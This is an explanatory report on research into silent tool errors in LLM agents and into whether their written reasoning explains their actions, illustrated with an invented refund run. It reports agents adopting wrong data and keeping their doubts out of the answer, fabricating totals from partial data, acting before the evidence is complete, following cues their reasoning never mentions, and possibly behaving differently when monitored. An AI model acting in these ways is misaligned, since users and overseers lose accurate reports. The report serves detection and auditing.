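Gong and colleagues tested the tool on BIRD queries from four systems, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. In the table, precision is the share of queries the tool flagged that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong queries that it flagged. F1 combines the two. The last column gives the recall from asking the model whether the query was correct. All figures are percentages.

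| System that wrote the queries | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall from asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 58.1 | 48.7 | 52.9 | 10.0 |
| DIN-SQL | 81.6 | 76.4 | 78.9 | 43.0 |
| MAC-SQL | 63.3 | 45.1 | 52.6 | 7.8 |
| CHESS | 52.5 | 44.7 | 48.2 | 15.7 |

SQLens found far more errors than the model did by checking its own queries. But for three of the four systems, it missed more than half of the wrong queries, and 37% to 47% of its alarms were false. It did best on DIN-SQL because that system made more obvious mistakes. The empty-filter signal alone caught 391 of DIN-SQL's wrong queries, compared with 47 of MAC-SQL's. Better models probably make fewer such mistakes, so the remaining errors will be harder to detect this way. The scores also depend on BIRD's reference queries, which have the defects described above. *ErrorLLM* (2026), a later detector, similarly combines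 fixed rules with a model's judgement.

An abnormal result is strong evidence that a query is wrong. In the three systems Gong and colleagues analysed signal by signal, at least 98% of queries with abnormal results were wrong. But the absence of an abnormal result is little reason to trust a query, since this signal caught only 7% of MAC-SQL's wrong queries.

### The query in the refund run

The same comparisons can test whether the refund agent made a semantic error in step 2. The request and the dictionary entry both give lateness in days, so the agent followed the entry correctly when it translated "more than 10 days late" as `delay > 10`, with the right column, comparison and number.

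The other checks also find no fault. The request calls for a list, and the query returned one. The model saw all 412 rows. The closing message mentions 412 customers, but the query returned 412 orders, so the investigator should check that no customer number appears twice. In the invented run, none does. SQLens would have little evidence to use, because the filter matches plenty of rows and the query contains no join or grouping. A model asked whether the query contradicts the documentation would correctly answer no.

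The dictionary entry gives the unit as days, so the investigator can stop looking for a mistake in the SQL and check whether the entry is right. If it had given hours, the agent would have been at fault for writing the same query, because its filter would have been wrong.

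## Detecting wrong data that arrives without an error message

In the invented refund run, the dictionary lookup succeeded and returned an ordinary but wrong definition, so the agent had no error message to react to. Researchers study this situation by deliberately giving agents wrong data and counting how often the agents use it. The agents often do, sometimes after writing that the data looks wrong, so an investigator can't treat a confident answer as a sign that the data behind it was correct.

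### Kinds of silent error

Different silent errors call for different checks. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind | Example | Check that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | A tool reports an average refund of 400 euros instead of 40 | Recompute the figure from the rows |
| Wrong unit | A column holds hours and the agent reads them as days | Compare it with something whose unit is known, such as two dates |
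| Label on the wrong entity | The tool gives the right number of late orders but names the wrong warehouse | Look up the rows for that warehouse |
| Outdated documentation | The dictionary describes a column as it was before a change | Test the description on a few rows |
| Partial data | The tool returns the first 100 of 412 rows as if they were all | Ask for the row count separately |

Several kinds of wrong data can occur together. In the refund run, outdated documentation led to a wrong unit. Checking whether a number looks reasonable can expose a wrong value or unit, but not a wrong label, because the number itself is right.

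Such errors are common in real services. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs query a service. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large. Six of the 14 APIs that could be tested with long lists cut them short, and three dropped a filter whose value contained a typo. None of these responses contained an error message.

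*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) reports 91 confirmed silent failures in 15 scientific resources that agents can reach through the ToolUniverse platform. Missing data or fields were the most common problem (38 cases), followed by faults in searching, filtering or ranking (20). Most failures arose before the data reached the agent. Of these, 52 arose in the resources' own APIs and 25 in the wrappers, the small programs that connect an agent to an API. In one case, an API omitted an organism's name, although the database's website displayed it. Singh and colleagues tested failures they already suspected, so their count is not an estimate of how often tools fail.

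### ToxicBench

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, September 2026) introduces ToxicBench, a benchmark for agents that analyse data. A proxy program between the agent and its tools runs each tool call normally, then changes the part of the result that contains the answer. The source tables stay correct, so the agent can still find the right answer by checking them again. In one task, the agent has to name the store with the highest revenue. The table lists Store B with $450,000, but the altered result shows Store A with the same amount.

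Tao and Yin ran 118 tasks with a GPT model in three agent programs, once with clean tool results and once with altered ones. All figures are percentages except the drop, which is in percentage points.

| Agent program | Success with clean returns | Success with altered returns | Drop | Adopted without checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99 | 67 | 32 | 38 |
| smolagents | 98 | 59 | 39 | 53 |
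| AutoGen | 92 | 66 | 26 | 27 |

The last column counts only runs in which the agent received an altered return. The success figures also include the 14% to 26% of runs in which it received none, so they understate the damage to agents that did receive one.

"Adopted without checking" means that the agent gave the altered answer, mentioned no problem and gathered no fresh evidence. Tao and Yin separately count adoption after checking, where the agent gathered relevant new evidence and still gave the altered answer. A log of tool calls is usually enough to tell the two apart. The remedy for not checking is to give the agent a reason to check, but if it checked and was still wrong, it may need a better source.

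The kind of error made a large difference. The next table shows percentages averaged over nine combinations of model and agent program, using GPT, Claude and Qwen models. The last two columns again cover only runs with an altered return.

| Alteration | Task success | Adopted without checking | Gathered fresh evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total or average multiplied by some factor | 50 | 62 | 21 |
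| Label moved to the wrong entity | 59 | 55 | 21 |
| Outdated documentation | 65 | 33 | 67 |
| Meanings of two columns exchanged | 96 | 0 | 46 |

Agents checked outdated documentation far more often than they checked wrong numbers, and the check usually worked. This is less encouraging for the refund run, because ToxicBench keeps a correct source for the agent to find. In the refund run, the dictionary was itself the source, so reading it again would have returned the same wrong unit.

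Tao and Yin also let the proxy alter later returns, with probabilities from 25% to 100%, to test what happens when checks are unreliable too. In these 1,572 runs the agent attempted each task twice, and 101 runs ended with the agent adopting altered data after checking it. In 78 of the 101, every relevant check had also returned altered data. In the other 23, at least one check had returned unaltered data, but software could match that data to the correct answer in only one run. In most of the 101 runs, therefore, the agent had probably never received the evidence it needed.

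The tables in ToxicBench have no more than 12 rows and the errors are artificial, so the percentages don't carry over to a company's database. The scoring seems sound, since human annotators agreed with it on task success in 192 of 200 runs. The paired design also makes the cause clear, because the same agents did well on the same tables when the returns were clean.

### Doubts that never reach the user

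A tool may return a wrong answer to a question that the model can answer correctly without it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models and three tools: a web search, a sub-agent (a second model that summarised documents), and a program that ran the agent's code to do arithmetic. The study replaced the answer in each tool result with a plausible wrong one. The adoption rate is the share of runs exposed to the wrong answer in which the agent used it in its final answer. The override rate is the same share, but counts only questions that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

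| Tool | Mean adoption rate (%) | Mean override rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Sub-agent | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code executor | 35.5 | 33.5 |

The override rate is the fairer measure of misplaced trust, since an agent that can't answer a question unaided has good reason to rely on a search engine. All 14 models correctly answered without a tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading altered search results. When the search results gave an answer that belonged to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, agents still adopted it in 12.6% of runs.

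Yang and colleagues gave part of the search test to four stronger, frontier models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. They did better, but each still adopted the wrong answer about half the time, with override rates of 33.3% to 40.0%. This check covered only web search, so it doesn't show how these models treat a database or a calculator.

Part of the problem seems to be specific to tools. Six models adopted wrong arithmetic results in 40.2% of runs when the code executor returned them, but in 1.8% when the user supplied the same results in the prompt. The two conditions also differed in whether the model could call a tool, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trust in the source.

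The written reasoning makes the failures look worse because it often mentions a conflict. In the arithmetic runs where two Qwen models adopted the wrong result and gave it to the user, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and stated the correct value in 73% and 64%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a conflict in 62.8% of the available reasoning summaries from search runs where it adopted the wrong result, and none of the corresponding answers warned the user. Across all the models, 4.2% of the answers that adopted a wrong search or arithmetic result included a warning. Most of these warnings came from one model, Muse, and without it the figure was 1.5%.

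An agent that expresses doubt in its reasoning but not in its answer leaves an investigator one of the best signs of a silent error, and a log that keeps only final answers would lose it. The absence of doubt is weaker evidence, because GPT and Gemini models provide only summaries of their reasoning, and the reasoning of the two GPT models tested mentioned a conflict in fewer than 15% of the runs where they adopted the wrong data. Whether written reasoning reflects what determined an action is a separate question.

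*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared silent errors with explicit ones. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks in which one tool call timed out, used a missing tool, had a renamed parameter, or returned a wrong value in the normal format. Another model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a silent one. But they also did so in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so some of the apparent detections of silent errors were probably luck.

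Agents noticed the three explicit faults about equally often, although each fault required a different next step. They seem to respond more to the error message than to the content. In Kraishan's tests, a silent error did little harm to the final state of the environment, because an agent that only reads and reports a wrong value does not change the environment. An investigator who compares only the final state would therefore miss the error.

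### From noticing to recovery

In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents correct an error as well as notice it, using nine e-commerce workflows and inputs from a company's production logs. They gave each agent the same recorded history up to a chosen point, followed by either the correct value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit failure. The agent then continued freely. It could always recover, because calling the original tool again would return correct data.

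Ten models completed 72% to 83% of the tasks with the correct value, 51% to 56% after an explicit failure, and only 28% to 40% after a silent error. They lost ground at three points:

- Noticing: the models identified the problem and tried to do something about it in only 21% to 34% of runs with a silent error.
- Refetching: among runs where the agent noticed, 65.5% succeeded if it called the original tool again and 38.7% if it didn't.
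- Using the result: about a third of the runs in which the agent noticed and refetched still failed.

In one of those last failures, the agent recovered the correct timestamps for a live broadcast and used them in its next call. It then changed its definition of the "opening warm-up" and picked the wrong comment. A log of this run would contain the wrong value, the agent's doubt, the new call and the right value. A reader who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the agent had repaired the error.

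A wrong value in a log may also have had no effect. For 21 of the 167 errors, a model acting as judge found that the right and wrong values led to the same business result. For example, average viewing times of 64 and 77 seconds both pass a threshold of 60. The investigator must therefore work out what the agent would have done with the correct value before attributing the action to the wrong one. In the refund run the difference is clear, with 37 refunds instead of 412.

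Errors early in a workflow were slightly easier to notice but did more damage, perhaps because more steps depended on them. RITE's list of error types includes outdated values, but Zhang and colleagues did not test them. An agent can't recognise that a value is out of date without evidence from another time, and the agents in the benchmark had none. The refund agent had almost no such evidence when it read its dictionary.

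### Partial data and missing evidence

An agent that receives half a table can do everything else correctly and still report a wrong total. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases and introduced nine kinds of fault into them. In one run, the agent read half the rows of a sales file and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the correct figure was $48,750.

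| Fault | Correct (%) | Wrong or unsupported answer (%) | Honest failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Permission denied | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| All nine kinds | 45.6 | 17.3 | 37.1 |

Kaynar and colleagues call the wrong answers fabrications, which is a little harsh for partial data, because many of these answers were correct calculations on incomplete rows. The true rate for partial data is probably higher than 38.3%, since in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, the return had nothing to cut and didn't change.

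The researchers call the mechanism "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts the damaged data when it first receives it and builds on it. In 91% of runs where a call returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated that call at most once. To test the effect of the content, the researchers kept the fault at the same point and changed only what the call returned. The agent gave wrong answers after 35.2% of partial results, 19.8% of empty results and 16.0% of outright refusals. A tool that can't return all the data therefore does less harm if it returns an error.

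Removing the agents' written reasoning raised the rate of wrong answers after partial data from 38% to 52%, so writing out their reasoning seems to help them catch some errors. Kraishan, however, found that models trained for long reasoning noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. Both findings can be true, because the first compares the same agent with and without written reasoning, while Kraishan compares differently trained models, in only three pairs.

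Agents also act when the crucial evidence never arrives. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 43 tasks that each called for one action, such as a refund, and then made one decisive record unavailable in each task. The agents acted less often than before, but each still acted in 20 to 23 of the 43 tasks (46.5% to 53.5%). In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent called the tool that should have supplied the record, though not necessarily before acting. Oddly, the agents acted in only 6 to 10 of the tasks when the person making the request assured them that someone had already checked the missing record.

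Lin and colleagues also describe a way to check a log for such actions without reading the agent's thoughts. For each action $a$, someone first lists the facts $R(a)$ that the agent must establish. Then

$$\text{Supported}(a) \iff \forall r \in R(a),\ r \text{ is established before } a.$$

An evidence ledger records which tool return each fact came from and which customer, order or payment it describes. If an agent is about to refund charge C2, reading that charge C1 was for $49.99 doesn't establish the amount of C2, even if the two amounts are equal. Across ten combinations of model and agent program, agents made between 37% and 67% of their attempts at a single action before the evidence was complete. When they waited for complete evidence, they nearly always acted correctly.

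The result of this check depends on what the list requires. In the refund run, all 412 refunds would pass if the retailer required only that the agent look up the meaning of "delay". If the retailer instead required a delivery date and a promised date for each order, the ledger would flag all 412 as unsupported, including the 37 that were due.

### Remedies compared

Dip and colleagues compared the usual remedies on the same tasks, in which an agent had to report how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The service silently ignored or misapplied part of the request, and returned the same wrong number if the agent asked again. The table gives the average share of wrong answers for seven open models.

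| Remedy | Wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 74.0 |
| Sending every call twice | 74.4 |
| A second model reviewing each call before it runs | 73.8 |
| A checklist in the prompt | 72.3 |
| A second model judging each result and advising the agent | 71.2 |
| A warning from a consistency check | 70.1 |
| The same warning, with permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2 |
| A second model judging each result and blocking suspect ones | 6.1 |
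| SilentGuard: the program withholds any count that fails the consistency check | 1.7 |

In the two rows with a judging model, that model also had the results of the consistency check. Without them, blocking left 70.8% of answers wrong, because a plausible wrong number gave the judge nothing to go on. The consistency check uses extra queries to the same service. Let $N(F)$ be the count for a set of conditions $F$, $C_k$ the last condition, and $F_{<k}$ the conditions without it. Then every record either meets the last condition or doesn't, so

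$$N(F) + N(F_{<k} \land \neg C_k) = N(F_{<k}).$$

Suppose the retailer's table holds 5,000 orders and 412 have a delay above 10. The other 4,588 don't, and the two counts add up to 5,000. If the database ignored the filter, it would return 5,000 for the first count, and the sum would be too large. The sum can be too small even when nothing is wrong, because an order with no recorded delay may fall into neither group.

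Evidence alone changed little because the agents tended to report a number anyway. When the judging model flagged a result, they still gave the flagged count in 77.4% of runs. Allowing the agents to give no answer helped some models much more than others, with wrong-answer rates ranging from 0% to 59%. Given a plain warning, three newer GPT-5.6 models gave wrong answers in 11.3%, 53.9% and 63.2% of runs. With SilentGuard, all three did so in at most 1.4% of runs.

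With SilentGuard, the user often gets no answer. Under these faults, agents using it answered "cannot be determined" in 95.8% of runs, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. This is usually worthwhile for a refund, since a customer can wait a day for a payment but the retailer may never recover one it made by mistake. It would not be worthwhile for a low-stakes question if a person could easily correct a wrong answer. Dip and colleagues also had the program try to repair the count by another route. On six new kinds of fault, 49 repaired counts were wrong although the program had marked them as verified, which is worse than leaving them out.

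Prompts have modest effects at best. Yang and colleagues told six models to check conflicting tool returns with further calls, which lowered adoption of wrong returns from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for the code executor. A prompt to compare returns with prior knowledge worked better for search (67.6%), but it also made agents reject some correct returns, and accuracy on those fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. In Kraishan's test, an instruction to check every result had no measurable effect. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent data, which helped after explicit errors but not after partial data, where agents didn't detect that anything was missing.

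Reliability labels had little more effect. Adoption was 75.4% without labels. When each search result came with a label and an instruction to consider it, adoption was 74.9% for results marked "High" and 70.3% for those marked "Low". Someone also has to know which sources should be marked "Low", and the retailer would probably have marked its official data dictionary as highly reliable.

Kaynar and colleagues used a stronger model to monitor the agent, together with code that compared the agent's final figures with the tool returns. This cut wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% across all faults, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% for partial data. The monitor started only after an error message appeared, so it never intervened in 224 of 324 runs with partial data. The code could miss absent rows because a total computed from half the rows agrees with the half the agent received.

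In RITE, Zhang and colleagues had three models decide whether to verify each tool result before using it. The models detected more errors and refetched more data, but completed only slightly more tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more than it had without this step.

### Checks that use the same bad source

How well a second attempt appears to work depends on what the agent reads the second time. In ToxicBench, running the task again raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 89% to 100%. The proxy altered only one return per task, so the second attempt could read clean data. A second run with instructions to verify the first answer scored 90%. Part of the 10-point gap came from the scoring program, since human annotators rated the two methods equal on a smaller set of 20 tasks.

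Tao and Yin then tested the role of the source directly, with 24 questions about three public datasets. After a first attempt with altered data, the agent either started again or reviewed its earlier work.

| Data available the second time | Correct after starting again | Correct after reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 48 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| Altered in the same way | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

Even a careful agent could not detect wrong data with a check that returned the same wrong data. The successful checks in ToxicBench's main tasks all used the original tables, so none of them could have exposed an error in those tables.

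Dip and colleagues found a similar limit with real APIs and faulty documentation. When the documentation gave a wrong filter name, agents answered wrongly in 89.8% of runs. Comparing each request with the API's published list of parameters reduced this to 21.0%, because the wrong name wasn't on the list. When the documentation gave the right filter name but the wrong format for its value, the same comparison didn't help, and every answer was wrong.

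The refund run belongs with the second case, because the column name was right but the documentation was wrong about what its values meant. Most of the remedies would have missed this error. A retry would have read the same dictionary entry, and a second model given that entry would have approved the filter of 10. SilentGuard's counts would have added up, because the database applied the filter correctly. A retry after step 3 could also have paid the customers twice. In another of Dip and colleagues' tests, sending every call twice caused an average of 2.36 repeated bookings, payments or messages per run.

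### Traces in the log and the missing date check

Silent errors leave no error message, but many leave something that an investigator can search for.

| Trace in the log | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A filtered count equals the unfiltered count | The service ignored the filter |
| The number of rows is exactly a page limit, such as 100 | Partial data |
| Some values are far outside the usual range | Wrong value or unit |
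| Two returns disagree about the same thing | At least one is wrong or outdated |
| The documentation is older than the last change to the table | Outdated documentation |
| The written reasoning doubts a return, or the agent repeats a call, but the answer contains no warning | The agent met a conflict and adopted the wrong value |

A label on the wrong entity may leave none of these traces. ToxicBench's proxy stores both the original return and the altered one, but an ordinary log records only the version the agent received. To find a wrong label, the investigator has to compare the return with the source, either in the service's records or in a copy of the data from the time of the run.

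The refund log contains two of the traces: the delay of 610 days and the old dictionary entry. Neither proves that the unit is wrong, since a parcel can get lost for months and an old definition can still be right. Proof requires a measure of lateness that doesn't depend on the dictionary, and the simplest is the delivery date minus the promised date. These are four of the 412 orders, with invented dates:

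| Promised | Delivered | Days late by the dates | Value of "delay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 26 February | 25 | 610 |
| 5 February | 16 February | 11 | 264 |
| 10 February | 12 February | 2 | 48 |
| 20 February | 20 February | 0 | 11 |

In the first three rows, "delay" is about 24 times the number of days, so the column must hold hours. The last parcel arrived on the promised day, 11 hours late, but the agent refunded it as if it were 11 days late.

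The agent could have made this comparison in step 2 by adding both dates to its query. A program in front of the refund system could also have made it and withheld every payment where the dates were 10 days or less apart. Because 375 of the 412 refunds were wrong, checking just one order at random would have had a 91% chance of exposing the error, and checking two would have had a 99% chance.

The comparison works because the dates come from a different source than the definition of "delay". It would not expose a wrong promised date, because the database would have used the same date to compute "delay", and the two figures would agree. To catch that error, the investigator would need the confirmation the retailer sent to the customer.

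## Judging whether the written reasoning explains the action

Comparing the "delay" column with the delivery dates proves that the column holds hours, but doesn't explain why the refund agent chose a filter of 10. In its written reasoning for step 2 of the invented run, the agent wrote, "The rule is more than 10 days, so I select delay above 10." Experiments suggest that such a sentence is good evidence of the action that follows it, but much weaker evidence of what led the model to write it.

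### Three links

Written reasoning explains an action only if three links hold.

| Link | Question about step 2 | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| From influence to reasoning | Does the reasoning mention what in fact led to the filter? | Change the suspected influence and run the agent again |
| From reasoning to conclusion | Does "delay above 10" follow from the reasons given? | Work through the argument |
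| From conclusion to action | Does the query filter on delay above 10? | Compare the reasoning with the tool call |

In the refund run, the last link holds because the query contains exactly the filter that the agent announced. The middle link holds if the column is in days, which the agent didn't write down in step 2. The first link is uncertain because the sentence doesn't mention the dictionary, and the agent may have assumed the unit was days.

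### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers test the first link by planting an influence, so that they know what changed the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always (A). According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a review of such work, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked (A), but their explanations never mentioned the order. When (A) was wrong, the models still wrote detailed arguments for it.

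In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Later papers summarise the result differently. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that the models disclosed the hint in well under 20% of cases, while *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives rates as low as 25% for some hint types. On either account, reasoning that didn't mention a hint was poor evidence that the hint had no effect.

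These experiments need a rule for deciding when a hint had an effect. *Lie to Me* (2026) asks each question with and without the hint and counts the hint as an influence if

$$a_{\text{hint}} \neq a_{\text{base}} \quad \text{and} \quad a_{\text{hint}} = a_{\text{target}},$$

where $a_{\text{base}}$ is the answer without the hint, $a_{\text{hint}}$ the answer with it, and $a_{\text{target}}$ the answer the hint points to. The study found 10,276 such cases. A model whose answers vary from one attempt to the next will sometimes switch to the target by chance, so a few of these cases probably involve no influence at all. They would make the reasoning look less faithful than it was.

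Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which frontier models answered "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. It also found cases where the reasoning contained no false reasons but left out so much that a reader could not have predicted the action from it.

For agents, it matters where an influence comes from. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. The models answered questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They also received a cue about the user's views, either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. The same cue appeared either in the user's message or in a tool return. A judging model then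 read the answer alone to decide whether it followed the cue, and the reasoning alone to decide whether it stated a decision to tailor the answer.

The main measure, the verbalised commitment rate, is the share of cue-following answers whose reasoning states that decision:

$$VCR = \frac{\text{answers that follow the cue, with the decision stated}}{\text{all answers that follow the cue}}.$$

If $CFR$ is the share of all answers that follow the cue, then $CFR \times (1 - VCR)$ is the share that follow it without stating the decision. Suppose 50 of 100 answers follow the cue and the reasoning states the decision in 20 of those. Then $CFR$ is 0.5 and $VCR$ is 0.4, so 30 of the 100 answers follow the cue without stating the decision.

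All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came in a tool return than when it came in the user's message. The difference ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for one of the OLMo models. Unacknowledged cue-following was also more common with tool returns on every model, by 0.03 to 0.21. Gema and colleagues then told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information. The difference in unacknowledged cue-following shrank on seven models and grew on four. On some of the seven, it shrank mainly because the models became worse at acknowledging cues in the user's message.

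The refund agent read its dictionary entry in a tool return, so an investigator can infer very little from the missing mention in step 2. The comparison with Gema and colleagues' test is loose, though, because the models in that test gave opinions rather than taking actions, and the tool call was already in the transcript when the model started. Their measure is also stricter than checking whether the reasoning mentions the cue. A second judging model gave every model a higher rate, but the main pattern held. Models can behave differently when someone appears to be monitoring them, so findings from a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

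### From reasoning to conclusion to action

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured the other two links with agents that played poker against each other. Poker suits this because a simple rule gives a sensible action for each decision. A player compares equity, the chance of winning the hand, with the pot odds, the cost of staying in divided by the pot after paying it. If the pot holds 15 chips and staying in costs 10, the pot odds are 10/25, or 0.4, so a player with equity below 0.4 should fold.

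To test the link between the agents' conclusions and their actions, Wang first searched their free text for phrases such as "should raise" and compared them with the action taken. Wang then had agents write their decision on a separate labelled line before acting.

| Model | Mismatch, phrase search (%) | Mismatch, labelled line (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0 | 1.8 |
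| DeepSeek-Reasoner | – | 1.4 |

Most of the apparent inconsistency came from the phrase search. A player who writes "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two actions, and the search often picked the wrong one. Anyone searching agent logs for contradictions should expect the same problem and read the flagged cases before concluding that an agent acted against its stated reasoning. The figure for DeepSeek-Reasoner covers only the 62% of responses that included the labelled line.

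To examine the link from reasoning to conclusion, Wang had Claude Haiku 4.5 write out its equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. Of 1,928 complete responses, 62.1% matched the reference action. Wang could classify 653 of the errors:

- In 37.8%, the agent's estimate of its equity was off by more than 0.15.
- In 33.4%, the estimate was reasonable and the rule correct, but the decision did not follow from them.
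- In 28.8%, the hand was a close call.

In one case of the second kind, the agent gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167, and correctly wrote that it should raise if the difference exceeded 0.05. It then called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". In nearly all of these errors (99.5%), the agent's action was too cautious. If the model had simply been bad at comparing numbers, it would have erred in both directions. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. They made up a much smaller share of DeepSeek-Reasoner's classifiable errors (8.4%).

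The finding about this second kind of error is the most secure, because it rests on comparing the agent's decision with the agent's own figures and rule. The other two depend on Wang's reference rule, which simplifies good poker. All the evidence comes from one game, and writing out labelled lines may have changed how the agents played.

In a log, an investigator can look for the same error by working through the agent's argument. If the refund agent had written "10 days is 240 hours, so I select delay above 10", the query would match the stated conclusion, but that conclusion would contradict the reasoning before it. Even when the conclusion follows from the reasoning and the query matches the conclusion, this doesn't show that the reasoning produced the query. The model might have arrived at the filter some other way and written an argument that happened to fit.

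### Swapping the reasoning

To find out whether reasoning produces an action, an experimenter has to change the reasoning and keep everything else the same. Mouseli and Moayedi did this in *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) with an agent that manages three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The agent has to archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked. It sees the state of every lock at the start. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and outputs the file's name but not its new state. If "beta.log" starts out unlocked and the job flips it once, the agent has to work out that the file is now locked. All the information it needs stays in the prompt.

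Mouseli and Moayedi used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can run with or without written reasoning. They measured the share of the agent's attempts to move or delete a file that targeted a locked file. For Qwen3-8B, this share fell from 22.8% without reasoning to 1.4–2.3% with reasoning before each command. For Qwen3.5-9B, it fell from 15.2% to 3.4–4.8%.

Most of this benefit came from reasoning again at each step. In eight-turn episodes, deleting the reasoning from earlier steps raised Qwen3-8B's rate by only about half a percentage point. Keeping the earlier reasoning helped more in sixteen-turn episodes, where it lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

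Old reasoning can also mislead the agent. In 75 test cases, an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, and the background job then locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without new reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 cases with the old notes in the prompt and in 10 without them. Even with new reasoning, it did so in 21. An investigator who finds a false statement in an agent's reasoning should therefore check whether it was true when the agent first wrote it.

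The next experiment tested whether the content of the reasoning matters or whether any extra text would have the same effect. The researchers put different texts before the command in 400 saved prompts for each model. The table gives violations as a percentage of attempts.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 40.4 |
| A row of dots as long as the reasoning | 46.6 | 39.6 |
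| Reasoning from a different episode | 82.1 | 40.0 |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 31.7 | 15.6 |
| The model's own reasoning | 5.8 | 4.3 |

Each percentage is based on between 25 and 128 attempts, so small differences mean little, but the model's own reasoning clearly helped far more than the correct table did. Even when given the table, the agent often moved files that the table listed as locked. The reasoning must therefore do more than supply the facts, and Mouseli and Moayedi suggest that it also connects them to what the agent is allowed to do.

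Finally, the researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start. They had the model write its reasoning for each history, then swapped the reasoning within each pair.

| File in the history | Reasoning written for | Qwen3-8B moved it (of 114) | Qwen3.5-9B moved it (of 104) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | Unlocked file | 45 | 41 |
| Locked | Locked file | 0 | 0 |
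| Locked | Unlocked file | 43 | 41 |

With the swapped reasoning, the agents moved the locked file, which the prompt still listed as locked, about as often as they had moved the unlocked one. When the researchers kept the reasoning the same and changed the history instead, the outcome changed in at most two pairs. In this experiment, the written reasoning was a cause of the action, not just a report of it.

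The result was less clear when the background job had flipped the lock since the start. Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 with its own reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B seldom moved the file with either text (12 of 303 pairs with the swapped reasoning and 7 with its own), so the swap made little difference.

Changing only the statements about the lock in the model's own reasoning changed the move in just one pair. The action seems to depend more on the plan in the reasoning than on any single fact stated there. So a false sentence in a log may not have caused the action, even if the reasoning as a whole did.

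Both models are small and come from the same developer, and the task has four files. The swapped text was also something the model would not have written for that history. Even if the written reasoning causes an action, it may leave out what shaped that reasoning. For example, a hint can influence the reasoning that leads a model to an answer without being mentioned in it, and the model can then act on that reasoning.

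### Reasoning that continues after the choice

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its reasoning to reach an answer from whether wrong reasoning changes what follows. The file-lock agents needed their reasoning and followed it even when it was wrong. In other settings, models write much of their reasoning after they have in effect made their choice.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied the model gpt-oss-20b as it moved around a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They wanted to know whether bad moves came from wrong information about the grid or from a failure to use correct information. From the model's activations, they estimated which state of the grid it represented. From its past moves, they inferred a value $g$ for each state. The belief-action gap is then

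$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_s[g(T(s,a'))] - \mathbb{E}_s[g(T(s,a))],$$

where $a$ is the move the agent made, $T(s,a)$ is the state it leads to from $s$, and $\mathbb{E}_s$ averages over the estimated states. The gap is zero if no other move had a higher expected value. If the best move is worth 5 and the agent makes one worth 3, the gap is 2.

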